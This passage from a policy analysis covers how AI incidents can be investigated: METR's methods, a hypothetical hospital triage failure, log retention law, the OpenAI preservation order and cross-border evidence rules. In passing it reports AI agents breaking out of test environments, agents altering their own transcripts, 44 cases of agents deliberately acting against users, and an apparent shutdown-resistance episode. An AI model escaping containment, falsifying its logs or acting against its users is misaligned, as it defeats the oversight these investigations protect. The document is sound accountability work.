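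Transcripts and the ability to rerun the model work best together. A transcript can suggest that an agent attacked because it believed its task was impossible. Investigators could test this by running the model again on a task it can complete. METR's investigators at OpenAI had transcripts but could not run this kind of test on the main model.

Searching the training data could help show whether the behaviour began in training. Researchers would describe the behaviour, such as an agent leaving its test environment, and have an AI model flag every matching training run. They could then check whether those runs had earned high scores. A strong match would suggest a cause, but the search could also miss the cause, because a model can learn a habit from thousands of examples that look nothing like the incident.

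Retraining the model without the flagged runs directly tests whether they contributed to the failure. If the retrained model no longer breaks out, they probably did. Retraining is likely to be the most expensive part of the investigation, and because chance affects all training, a single comparison is weak evidence. A developer could reduce the cost by using a smaller model or repeating only the last stage of training, but the result might not hold for the original model. METR treats retraining as helpful for especially thorough investigations and does not expect it in every case.

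METR wants these investigations to establish whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the root cause. If the cause was a weak barrier, the company may only need to strengthen it, but if training rewarded breaking out, the next model may look for another gap. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could give the public the basic facts sooner. It would reserve the deepest investigations for the worst incidents, which seems sensible because its May report alone documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

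### Finding the cause in the hospital

The triage assistant probably had no hidden objective, so its investigator could leave out the most expensive items on METR's list, at least at first. She has to find out whether the failure came from a bad model update, a bad prompt or a fault in the software around the model.

She would begin with the request logs for the patients the assistant misjudged. Suppose half the requests are missing blood results. She can add the results and send those requests to the new model again. If it now rates the patients as urgent, the missing data contributed to the error. She should also send the incomplete requests to the old model. If the old model rates the same patients as urgent, the update contributed too, because it removed a safety margin that had been hiding the software fault.

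The requests that were complete allow a test of the prompt. The software firm's system prompt might tell the assistant to avoid raising unnecessary alarms. The investigator could write a clearer version, which adds that possible sepsis is always urgent, and run both models with both prompts on a large set of invented patients. She might get these hypothetical results:

| Share of sepsis cases rated as able to wait | Firm's prompt | Clearer prompt |
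|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3% | 3% |
| New model | 15% | 4% |

In this case, neither the update nor the prompt would have done much harm alone. The old model had largely ignored the instruction about alarms, while the new one followed it too literally. An investigator who tested the model without the firm's prompt might have found nothing wrong, and one who read only the prompt would have found a sentence that had caused no trouble before. If the new model had missed 15% with both prompts, the investigator would mainly suspect the update. If both models had missed 15% with the firm's prompt, the investigator would suspect the prompt and look for another reason why the errors began when they did.

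Unclear instructions have misled researchers before. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, discusses an experiment in which a model seemed to resist being shut down. But the model was confused about whether to finish a set of maths problems or allow the shutdown, and the behaviour disappeared once the instructions gave the shutdown priority. Gemini 3 Pro was explicitly told to use only one tool. It broke this rule when the tool stopped working properly, but not when the instructions explained what to do if the tool failed. In the hospital, if a clearer prompt removed the errors, the software firm would have a quick fix. That would not settle who was responsible, because the firm could reply that its prompt had worked until someone changed the model without telling the firm.

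Detecting a smaller effect takes many more tests. If the update had raised the share of missed cases from 3% to 6%, the investigator would need to test each model on about 750 invented patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The logs contain too few real patients to establish a difference that small. Running the same few cases hundreds of times would help little, because it would measure how consistently a model handles those cases, not how it handles sepsis in general.

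To check for a fault in the cloud host's software, the investigator would send identical requests, with the same settings, to the host's servers and to the same model on the developer's own machines. If only the host's answers are poor, the weights are not the problem. This test could miss an intermittent fault, as it might have missed Anthropic's routing error at first. The investigator would then want the host's records of which servers handled the misjudged patients' cases.

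These tests require black-box access to both versions of the model, along with the system prompt, the logs and some help from the host, but not the weights. That is more access than an ordinary customer has, but much less than METR would want after an attack by hundreds of agents. It would probably be enough to decide whether to restore the old model, rewrite the prompt or repair the connection to the laboratory.

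White-box access becomes useful if the update caused the failure and the developer cannot explain why. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and identified the subject of the new training significantly more accurately than agents that could only ask questions. With a similar comparison, an investigator might find that the developer had trained the new model on conversations that reward reassurance. However, the fine-tuning in the study was narrow, and a commercial update may change many things at once. Checking the developer's training records and interviewing the engineers who chose the data would be quicker, if the investigator had access to them.

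Nearly all of these comparisons need the old model. If the developer has deleted it, the investigator can complete only the bottom row of her table. She can still show that the clearer prompt prevents most of the errors, but not that the hospital's patients were safer before the update.

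## Whether cloud records survive and can be trusted

To explain the hospital's failure, an investigator needs the old model and the text of the requests that went wrong. Companies may delete both on an ordinary schedule before any outsider knows about the failure, and a legal right to demand them would then be of little use. Records that survive may be incomplete or altered.

### How long companies keep the text

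Companies often keep cloud records for only 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company removes business customers' requests and the model's answers from its API logs after 30 days. It also erases deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep them. AWS keeps its copy of Claude Fable 5 traffic for no more than 30 days, and a 30-day limit also restricted the Microsoft inquiry.

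Access records often outlast the text of prompts and responses. AWS, for example, shows customers the past 90 days of activity in their accounts by default. An investigator who arrived in the third month might be able to prove that the triage assistant called the model at 2:10 one morning, but not what the prompt or response contained.

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which OpenAI never logs their requests or the answers. A firm that handles patients' data has good reason to want one, because OpenAI then holds no record that someone could steal or leak. But the firm's own logs, if it keeps any, are then the only record of what the model received.

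Customers can also hold the keys that encrypt their stored records. A cloud host that receives a legal demand may then be able to hand over only scrambled data, and a customer that destroys the key makes every copy unreadable. AWS's key service waits 7 to 30 days before destroying a key. An order to keep records should therefore also cover the keys.

When records are missing, often nobody has tried to hide anything. Verma and colleagues list poor system logging among the organisational obstacles to auditing AI, and note that developers tend to treat documentation as optional because they work quickly and on several projects at once.

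### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets a longer minimum for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, here the software firm, to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, here the hospital. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed all three duties without changing their wording.

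Six months would be much better than 30 days, but the duty has several gaps. Each company must keep only the logs under its control, so its duty does not cover copies that the model's developer or the cloud host holds. Other laws, especially data protection law, can shorten the period. Article 12 requires logging of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't expressly require the full text of each request. A firm might argue that the time, the model version and the final rating are enough. From those records, an investigator could count the patients whom the assistant told to wait, but could not tell whether their blood results had reached the model.

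Contracts could close some of these gaps. Under Article 25, the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply with the Act. The software firm could use that agreement to require the developer to keep old versions of the model available. The European Union has now made a breach of the duty to make such an agreement punishable by a fine.

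The logging duty takes effect with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, explains that the original date of August 2026 was postponed because the technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance were not ready.

Even then, a system already on the market comes under these rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030. A triage assistant sold to a private hospital in 2027 could therefore be exempt from the logging duty for years. Disputes are likely over whether a new underlying model counts as a significant design change.

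Article 73 requires the provider to investigate after a serious incident. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A nearly identical rule in European medical-device law already applies.

This is weaker than a freeze, because the provider has to inform the authorities but does not need their permission and does not have to keep a copy of the unaltered system. The rule also binds only the provider. If the software firm did not change its assistant but the developer moved the model's alias to a newer version, the system would still change, and the firm might not notice.

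### Deadlines for reporting

An authority cannot ask for records until it hears of the incident. Reporting deadlines therefore affect how much evidence is left.

| Rules | Who reports | Longest time allowed | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider of the system | 15 days | 10 days after a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
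| EU medical-device law | Manufacturer | 15 days | 10 days after a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 days for a serious public health threat |
| EU code of practice for the most advanced models | Developers that signed it | 15 days | 10 days after a death; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | Developer | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
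| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer | 72 hours | None |

These state laws, like the reporting duty in Illinois, target catastrophic risks and would probably not cover a faulty triage assistant. In the hospital's case, the current deadline comes from medical-device law, which would still govern most reports about the assistant after the AI Act's rules take effect. In the European Union, reports of serious incidents involving AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly now go to that office first.

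These deadlines generally run from when a company becomes aware of the incident or establishes that one has occurred. The weeks before anyone suspects the assistant do not count toward the deadline, but the logs still age during them.

### The hospital, day by day

Suppose the software firm has turned on request logging but deletes each entry after 30 days. On days 0, 5 and 11, the assistant wrongly tells patients with sepsis, three in all, that they can wait. None of them dies, and the firm takes the full 15 days to report.

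| Day | What happens | Misjudged requests still on record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The assistant misjudges the first patient | 1 |
| 5 | It misjudges the second | 2 |
| 11 | It misjudges the third | 3 |
| 12 | A doctor connects the three cases | 3 |
| 14 | The hospital tells the software firm, and the reporting period begins | 3 |
| 29 | The firm reports to the authority | 3 |
| 30 | The firm's system deletes the first request | 2 |
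| 35 | It deletes the second | 1 |
| 36 | The authority asks for the logs and allows 14 days for an answer | 1 |
| 41 | The system deletes the third request | 0 |
| 50 | The firm answers that it has no matching records | 0 |

The firm has met its reporting deadline and answered the authority's letter on time. A careful firm would have stopped the deletions on day 14, and one that let them continue after day 36 might have to justify that to a court. But automatic deletion continues until somebody turns it off, and the staff who answer the letter may not manage the logs.

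A preservation order would have to take effect by the end of day 29 to save all three requests. On day 36 it would save one, and from day 41 it would save none. An order saves a record only if the failure is discovered and reported, and the order issued, before the retention period ends. Here discovery and notice to the firm took 14 days and the report took 15, which left the authority one day. If a patient had died, the 10-day reporting deadline would have left six days. If logs had been kept for six months, the authority would have had about five months. Under a zero-retention contract, if the firm kept no logs either, no order could have arrived in time.

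An authority is unlikely to issue an order within a day of receiving a report. The duty to preserve should therefore begin when a company learns of a possible serious incident. A later order could extend or narrow the duty. The AI Office's power to order that records be kept does not cover the triage assistant.

### The order against OpenAI

The best-known test of a preservation order on AI records comes from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other news organisations joined the suit (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, which they could learn from users' conversations.

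In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep its records of ChatGPT's outputs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang declined to order OpenAI to keep them all, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would save this material without an order, and the publishers had given evidence that the volume was significant. In *Order* (Wang, 2025), the judge directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. The order came 120 days after the publishers' request, long enough for the contents of a 30-day log to be completely replaced four times.

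The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts, the Team plan for small businesses, and ordinary API traffic, which is how a company like the German software firm would use OpenAI's models. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the university version of ChatGPT, or zero-retention customers. OpenAI stored the saved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users and that the publishers were speculating about what deleted chats might contain. The software developer Willison (2025) thought paying API customers might switch to competitors whose retention policies no court had overridden. District Judge Sidney Stein still upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete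 chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

That inference is reasonable, but it is a better reason to keep some deleted chats than to keep all of them. Most users who delete a conversation about their health or marriage have nothing to do with newspaper articles. An order after an incident could usually be much narrower. In the hospital's case, it could cover one customer, one model and a few weeks.

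The two sides agreed to end the arrangement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from the general duty as of 26 September, after about four and a half months. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving the output of accounts linked to about 90 websites that the publishers had listed. This narrower duty resembles what an incident investigator would need, but the parties agreed to it only after OpenAI had saved nearly everything for months.

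### What OpenAI later produced

The largest set of conversations that the publishers first received was a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Those dates fall outside the months the order covered, and the sample excluded business and API customers. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the court told OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over the sample with identifying details removed, and that Judge Stein affirmed this in January 2026.

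OpenAI delivered the chats in December with more than 19 billion redactions applied by an AI tool. Judge Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

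The parties dispute whether OpenAI obeyed the preservation order. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats and had to replace more than a million of those chosen for the sample because they no longer existed. It replaced another 731,402 because of a processing error. The motion also alleges that, after the lawsuit began, OpenAI destroyed nearly all its API logs, which are the records most like the hospital's.

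OpenAI accuses the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It describes its conduct as routine for such a large case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion, so the allegations remain one side's account. But Judge Wang said in February 2026 that it was an open question whether OpenAI had complied.

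The case suggests that an order should specify which records a company keeps and in what form. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI holds logs in searchable tables for 30 days and then deletes or compresses them, and compressed logs are extremely hard to search. OpenAI told the court in 2025 that removing personal details from 20 million chats would take three to four weeks, on top of retrieving and decompressing them. The publishers say it had already done this for a much larger set. An investigator trying to stop a continuing failure could not wait for the dispute to end.

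An order to preserve records also needs an early check. The investigator could ask the company to retrieve ten named records in the first week. If any were missing, she would know while there was still time to save others. The publishers learned about the missing chats only when OpenAI prepared the sample, months after the order.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A log that survives can still be false. In the Hugging Face inquiry, agents had altered parts of their own transcripts, and a company's employee could do the same to a database. A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable, though it does not prevent them.

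The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short number, its fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint is computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing one entry changes its fingerprint and every later one.

In a toy version that can be checked by hand, each entry records only how many minutes the assistant said a patient could wait. Each new fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous one by 31, adding the minutes and dividing by 997. The chain starts from 1. Someone later changes the second entry from 240 minutes to 10, so that the assistant seems to have treated the patient as urgent.

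| Entry | Original minutes | Original fingerprint | Altered minutes | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 151 | 120 | 151 |
| 2 | 240 | 933 | 10 | 703 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 916 |

The third entry is unchanged, but its fingerprint has gone from 70 to 916. In this toy version, a forger could easily find a different set of entries whose final fingerprint is also 70. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with a real function such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 256 binary digits long.

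The person who alters the log may also control the fingerprints and could recalculate them all, so the chain offers little protection against the log's owner unless an outsider holds a copy of a recent fingerprint. If the software firm had sent the hospital the number 70 that night, it could not later present a log ending in 916 without being caught. AWS offers customers a version of this for their access records. Every hour it produces a signed file with the fingerprints of the latest logs and links it to the previous file.

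A firm can also delete private text, such as a patient's words, without breaking the chain, provided each link is built from a fingerprint of the text and the firm keeps that fingerprint. Someone could still guess a short deleted entry by testing every likely value against the fingerprint, so the firm should mix a secret random number into each entry before fingerprinting it and delete that number together with the text.

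A hash chain cannot prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the scaffolding recorded "blood results attached" when the laboratory had sent nothing, the chain would preserve the error. An agent that can write to its own log before the log is sealed can falsify it, so the logging software should run where the agent cannot access it.

A chain also cannot prove that the log is complete. If the assistant handled four patients and recorded three, the three entries would still form a valid chain. An investigator can find the fourth only by comparing the log with a record someone else kept, such as the hospital's list of patients or the cloud host's count of calls. METR's investigators measured the gaps in OpenAI's transcripts this way.

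### Why the failure may not happen again

Even with a complete and honest log, an investigator who resends a request that produced a wrong answer may get the right one. A language model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random, from candidates with different probabilities. Engineers can reduce this randomness, but small differences in the model's calculations may remain. Servers process many requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which a chip adds rounded numbers, which can slightly change the result. Occasionally this leads the model to choose a different word, and the rest of the answer can then change too.

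Rare failures therefore take many attempts to reproduce. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong rating to a particular request 1% of the time. An investigator who repeats the request 20 times has only an 18% chance of seeing the error. She needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance, and about 3,000 if the error rate is 0.1%. A company that tried the request five times and reported that it "could not reproduce the problem" would have provided almost no evidence that the problem doesn't exist.

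The software and data around the model may also have changed. The developer may have updated a safety filter without renaming the model, or the software firm may have edited its prompt. The laboratory may have filled in a result that was missing that night. If the assistant now fetches the complete record, the investigator is testing a different case. She needs the tool's original reply so that she can give it to the model instead of running the query again.

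Finally, the developer may have withdrawn the model from sale. It can still keep the weights, and Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for as long as the company exists. This commitment is valuable, but repeating the hospital's request would also require the software that ran the model, the settings and suitable hardware.

### What to freeze after an incident

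A preservation duty should cover enough material to reconstruct the failure as well as read about it. The first items listed below are likely to disappear soonest.

| What to freeze | In what form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, answers and any written reasoning | Full text, searchable, with the encryption keys | Many logs last only 30 days |
| Tools' replies | Exactly as the model received them | The laboratory or another source may correct its data later |
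| Prompt, scaffolding, filters and routing settings | Dated copies from before and after the failure | Companies can change these without changing the model's name |
| Old and new model versions | Weights and runtime software that investigators can have run for them | A comparison needs both |
| Access and change records | Complete, including deletions and changes to the logs themselves | They show who could have altered the evidence |
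| Test results, approvals and staff messages | From the decision to update until the present | They show what people knew |

The developer can keep the weights on its own premises, and the software firm can keep the patients' text. Each company would seal its copy, give the investigator a digital fingerprint of it and name the person responsible for it. The duty to preserve these copies should have an end date, after which the software firm deletes the patients' text unless the investigator justifies keeping it longer.

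Saving a copy of the system need not delay the repair. On day 14 the software firm could save the prompt, settings and logs, ask the developer to keep both versions of the model, and switch the hospital back to the old version the same day. Switching first might protect the next patient just as well but lose the evidence of why three earlier patients had waited.

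## Access to logs and models across borders

In the hospital's case, the patients and the software firm are in Germany, the servers are in Ireland, and the developer and the cloud host's parent company are in the United States. Who controls a record often matters more than where it is stored. A German authority can order the software firm to download its own request logs from Ireland, but it cannot send inspectors to an office in California. *Navigating Public International Law*, a study of inspections by the European Central Bank, explains that such visits conflict with international law, which bars a state from enforcing its rules in another state's territory.

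| Evidence | Who controls it | Main law | Can the holder refuse a German authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' entries and patients' notes | Hospital | German and EU law | No, if the authority has power to demand them |
| System prompt and request logs | Software firm, through its account on Irish servers | German and EU law | No, on the same condition |
| Routing records and any second copy of the traffic | Cloud host | Irish, EU and US law | Usually, unless an Irish or US authority backs the demand |
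| Change history, training records and old weights | Developer | US law and the EU's AI Act | Yes, though the European Commission could fine it for refusing a demand of its own |
| What the engineers remember | Engineers in the United States | US law | Yes, unless a US court or agency compels them |

If the software firm kept its logs, the German authority can see the model's inputs and outputs without foreign help. It needs foreign help mainly to learn what changed in the model, and why.

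### Routes built for criminal cases

The traditional route is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence for a criminal case. A German prosecutor who wanted the host's copy of the sepsis conversations would send a request to the US Justice Department. A US prosecutor would then have to persuade a judge that the request met the American standard for a search warrant. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to fulfil such requests.

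Preserving data can be faster than obtaining it. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which both countries have joined, German police can ask for data to be kept for at least 60 days to allow time for the formal request. But a private auditor cannot use either procedure, and a medical-device authority can do so only if prosecutors take up the case.

US investigators once had a similar problem. In 2013 Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland, and an appeals court later ruled that a US warrant did not cover them. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* (2018) calls it one of the first major changes in years to the law in this area. The Act's main rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2018), covers any customer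 data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", inside or outside the United States. With a warrant, American police could therefore obtain the software firm's logs from a US host's servers in Ireland.

The Act helps foreign governments only if they have an agreement with the United States. Without one, US law generally forbids American providers to give them the contents of communications. Congress recognised in the Act's findings, which appear in CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*, that a foreign government could order a company to disclose data that US law forbids it to disclose.

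An agreement lifts the ban for certain orders. The first two agreements, with the United Kingdom and Australia, took effect in 2022 and 2024. Each order must concern a serious crime, identify a specific person or account, and not target Americans. The EU and the United States began negotiating an agreement in 2019. An agreement on these terms would not help an auditor, or a regulator without a criminal case.

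### What a company "controls"

The CLOUD Act does not define "possession, custody, or control", as Swire and colleagues (2020) note in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*. In other disputes, some American courts have asked whether a company has a legal right to obtain a record. Others use a broader test and ask only whether the company can obtain it in practice.

The developer of the hospital's model would probably fail both tests for the host's request logs if, as at AWS, it cannot enter the accounts where its model runs. The host's US parent has practical control of a file in Ireland if the parent's administrators can retrieve it, and the parent may also have a legal right to demand the file from its Irish subsidiary. But the parent could not read an encrypted file if only the software firm holds the key.

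The Act could also apply to the software firm. According to Inside Privacy (2019), a law firm's blog, a European technology company's US subsidiary may have to produce data held by its parent if the subsidiary controls that data. A sales office in Boston would probably have to comply if its staff can open the parent's log database, but would have a good reason to refuse if they cannot.

### Europe's ten-day orders

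Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let prosecutors and judges in one member state send orders for electronic evidence directly to a service provider's office or representative in another. The law firm Reed Smith says the regulation replaces mutual legal assistance as the main channel for such evidence. A provider has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. HaystackID, a company that manages electronic evidence, reports that ignoring an order can cost up to 2% of worldwide annual turnover, and that the system covers every member state except Denmark.

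A separate order can stop a provider from deleting data. It lasts 60 days and can be extended by 30, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*. In the hospital's case, this could preserve the host's copy of the conversations while a prosecutor prepared a demand for it.

A US company can be subject to these orders even if it has no office in Europe. As the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) explains, a companion directive requires providers that offer services in the EU to name an establishment or legal representative there, with the authority and resources to comply. But Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found significant gaps in implementation in the Netherlands and many other member states when the system started.

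The orders are available only for criminal matters, so they would not cover a faulty update that involved no crime. To demand the text of a request, a prosecutor must normally suspect an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Negligently injuring someone carries exactly that maximum in Germany, so the sepsis cases could qualify if prosecutors suspected that a person had been careless.

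An order would give prosecutors only data already stored when it arrives, as the law firm Bird & Bird points out, so it cannot make a firm start logging. It covers information about users and their communications, but not model weights or a developer's change history. If disclosure would break US law, the provider can object, and a court in the country that issued the order must then decide whether to uphold the order.

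### Two American routes for civil cases

Two less well-known US laws could help in non-criminal cases. The first, Section 1782 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code, lets a federal court order someone in its district to give documents or testimony for use in a foreign proceeding. If a patient sued the software firm in Germany, she could ask a US court for the developer's change history and sworn answers from the engineer who approved the update.

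The court may refuse a request even when Section 1782 allows it. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that the chip maker AMD could use Section 1782 to seek documents from Intel for a European Commission competition inquiry, but the lower court then denied the request. The Commission had said it did not want the help. The foreign proceeding must also be before a court or other public body with power to decide the matter. A private audit would not count, and a purely fact-finding inquiry by an accident board might not either.

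The second law, the US SAFE WEB Act, lets the FTC use its own powers to collect evidence for a foreign agency. The foreign case must concern fraud, deception or other conduct similar to what the FTC may pursue. Poor performance on sepsis would not be enough. But if the developer had promised customers a fixed version and then changed it, a German agency with power over misleading commercial practices might be able to argue that its case qualifies. The FTC can decline, and the provision expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

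Both laws depend on an American institution agreeing to help. They suit investigators who can wait several months and already know which documents they want. If patients were still using the assistant, these laws would be a poor way to find out what had gone wrong.

### Laws against handing over evidence

European law creates similar obstacles for American investigators. Suppose California's attorney general opened an inquiry into the developer and demanded the hospital's logs from the software firm. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a foreign court's or agency's order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The firm might still be able to comply, because Article 48 leaves open the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad, but it would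 first have to establish which ground applied to patients' health data.

Removing the names would not necessarily help, because data that someone can trace back to a patient remains personal. If the data were anonymous, Article 32 of the EU's Data Act would apply instead. It requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where disclosure would conflict with EU or national law. Without an international agreement, the provider may comply with a foreign order only if the foreign legal system offers certain safeguards, such as requiring the order to be specific and proportionate and allowing a court to review the provider's objections. Even then, the provider should hand over as little as possible.

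China's rule is stricter. Article 36 of its Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. The fine can reach five million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases, and the authorities can also close a business. If the triage assistant ran on a Chinese model, a German investigator might be able to download the weights and test them freely, because many Chinese developers publish theirs. But if a German authority demanded training records stored in China, the developer would still need Beijing's permission to hand them over.

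These laws have a legitimate purpose, since without them a foreign government could use an investigation as a pretext to collect patients' records or a rival's trade secrets. But companies can also invoke them selectively. A developer with something to hide can cite the first legal obstacle as a reason to refuse, without looking for the exceptions that a cooperative developer would seek.

### Export controls on model weights

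Moving a model abroad raises a separate problem because governments may treat its weights as sensitive technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most compute-intensive closed models to many countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

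Even without that rule, the general export regulations restrict transfers to embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations, and military or weapons programmes. They would not normally prevent a US developer from sending weights to a German public laboratory, but an investigator in China would face a much greater risk of refusal. Published weights are generally exempt from these controls.

The developer's security concerns would probably be a bigger obstacle in Germany than the export regulations. But the US government could bring back the controls at short notice, so a long-term inspection scheme should not depend on shipping weights across a border. Inspectors can send test questions to a model and receive answers without moving the weights.

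### Opposition from Washington

The US government also objects to the EU regulating American technology companies in the first place. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 21 July 2026 that members of Congress wanted an investigation into two European laws on digital markets and online platforms. Three days later, President Trump announced an investigation of EU trade practices, complaining of unfair fines on American companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). He had threatened new tariffs over a fine of about $1 billion on Google (South China Morning Post, *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU*, 2026).

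That dispute was not about the AI Act, but a large fine on an American AI developer could easily provoke a similar reaction. Nagrath (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that the Act burdens US firms most and could help China catch up. She wants simpler European rules and closer cooperation with Washington. Her concern about cost applies much more to the Act's continuing duties than to a single investigation after patients have been harmed.

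US companies may also face pressure from their own regulator. In August 2025 the FTC's chairman warned large US technology firms that they could break US law by weakening Americans' privacy or security to satisfy a foreign government. A European request for a broad sample of conversations from around the world might raise that problem, but a request for 20 coded patient records should not. Narrow requests are therefore better for privacy and easier to defend to US regulators.

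### A developer with no European office

The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A developer outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative there, unless it publishes the model under a free and open licence and the model poses no systemic risk. The representative must keep the technical documentation for ten years and answer the AI Office's requests.

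The European Commission has already used its powers to request information from developers of the most advanced models around the world, Constantin reports, citing the Commission's Henna Virkkunen. These first requests covered, among other subjects, whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

However, a representative might hold the documentation without having access to transcripts, old weights or the engineers who made a decision. The Commission could fine the developer for withholding access, but a fine is hard to collect from a company with no European assets, because American courts generally do not enforce other countries' penalties.

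The stronger threat is to restrict the model's sale in the EU. This would matter to a developer with many European customers, but it would also cut those customers off. If the German hospital had come to depend on the triage assistant, the Commission would have to consider the harm to patients before restricting sales. The Commission would have even less leverage over a developer that had published its weights, because European companies could keep using the copies they had downloaded.

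### European inspectors and the banks' cloud hosts

Financial regulators have more experience than AI regulators with suppliers that operate from abroad. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is meant to stop a technology failure at one supplier from spreading through the financial system. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* counts 3,383 major incidents, about a third of which affected more than one country.

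DORA works partly through contracts. If a bank relies on a technology supplier for a critical function, the contract must give the bank, its chosen auditor and its regulator unrestricted rights to inspect the supplier and copy important documents. A German bank that used a faulty AI model to screen payments would therefore have a contractual right of access to the direct supplier of that service, wherever the supplier kept its records. The hospital has no such right unless it negotiated one, and a single hospital has little bargaining power.

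The rules also put the most important suppliers under direct supervision. In November 2025 three EU financial authorities designated 19 of them as critical, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Each company has one of these authorities as its lead overseer, which can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. If a company obstructs it, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months.

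A designated company based outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within a year or lose its financial customers. A subsidiary has an office, staff and assets, so it is more useful to inspectors than the AI Act's authorised representative. But *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports concerns that regulators' control over the cloud providers could still be limited.

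Those concerns are justified if the evidence is in America. Springlex's *Exercise of the powers of the Lead Overseer outside the Union* (2022) reproduces Article 36, the rule for inspections abroad. The overseer must first try to get what it needs within the EU. The inspection must be necessary and directly related to services for European financial companies. The supplier must consent, and the foreign government must be notified and not object.

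Inspectors who meet these conditions can enter the premises, examine and copy records, and interview people who agree to talk. They cannot seal the building or summon the supplier's representatives, although they can do both within the EU. If the supplier or its government refuses, the overseer must work from the information it has, explain how the refusal affected its work, and take this into account in its recommendations. National regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the supplier.

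The overseers also need a cooperation agreement with the host country's authorities for visits to run smoothly. Before signing one, they check that the foreign authority protects confidential information to the standard EU law requires. EIOPA, one of the three EU authorities, lists only the UK's financial regulators as having passed. It lists no American authority, although most of the largest cloud hosts are American.

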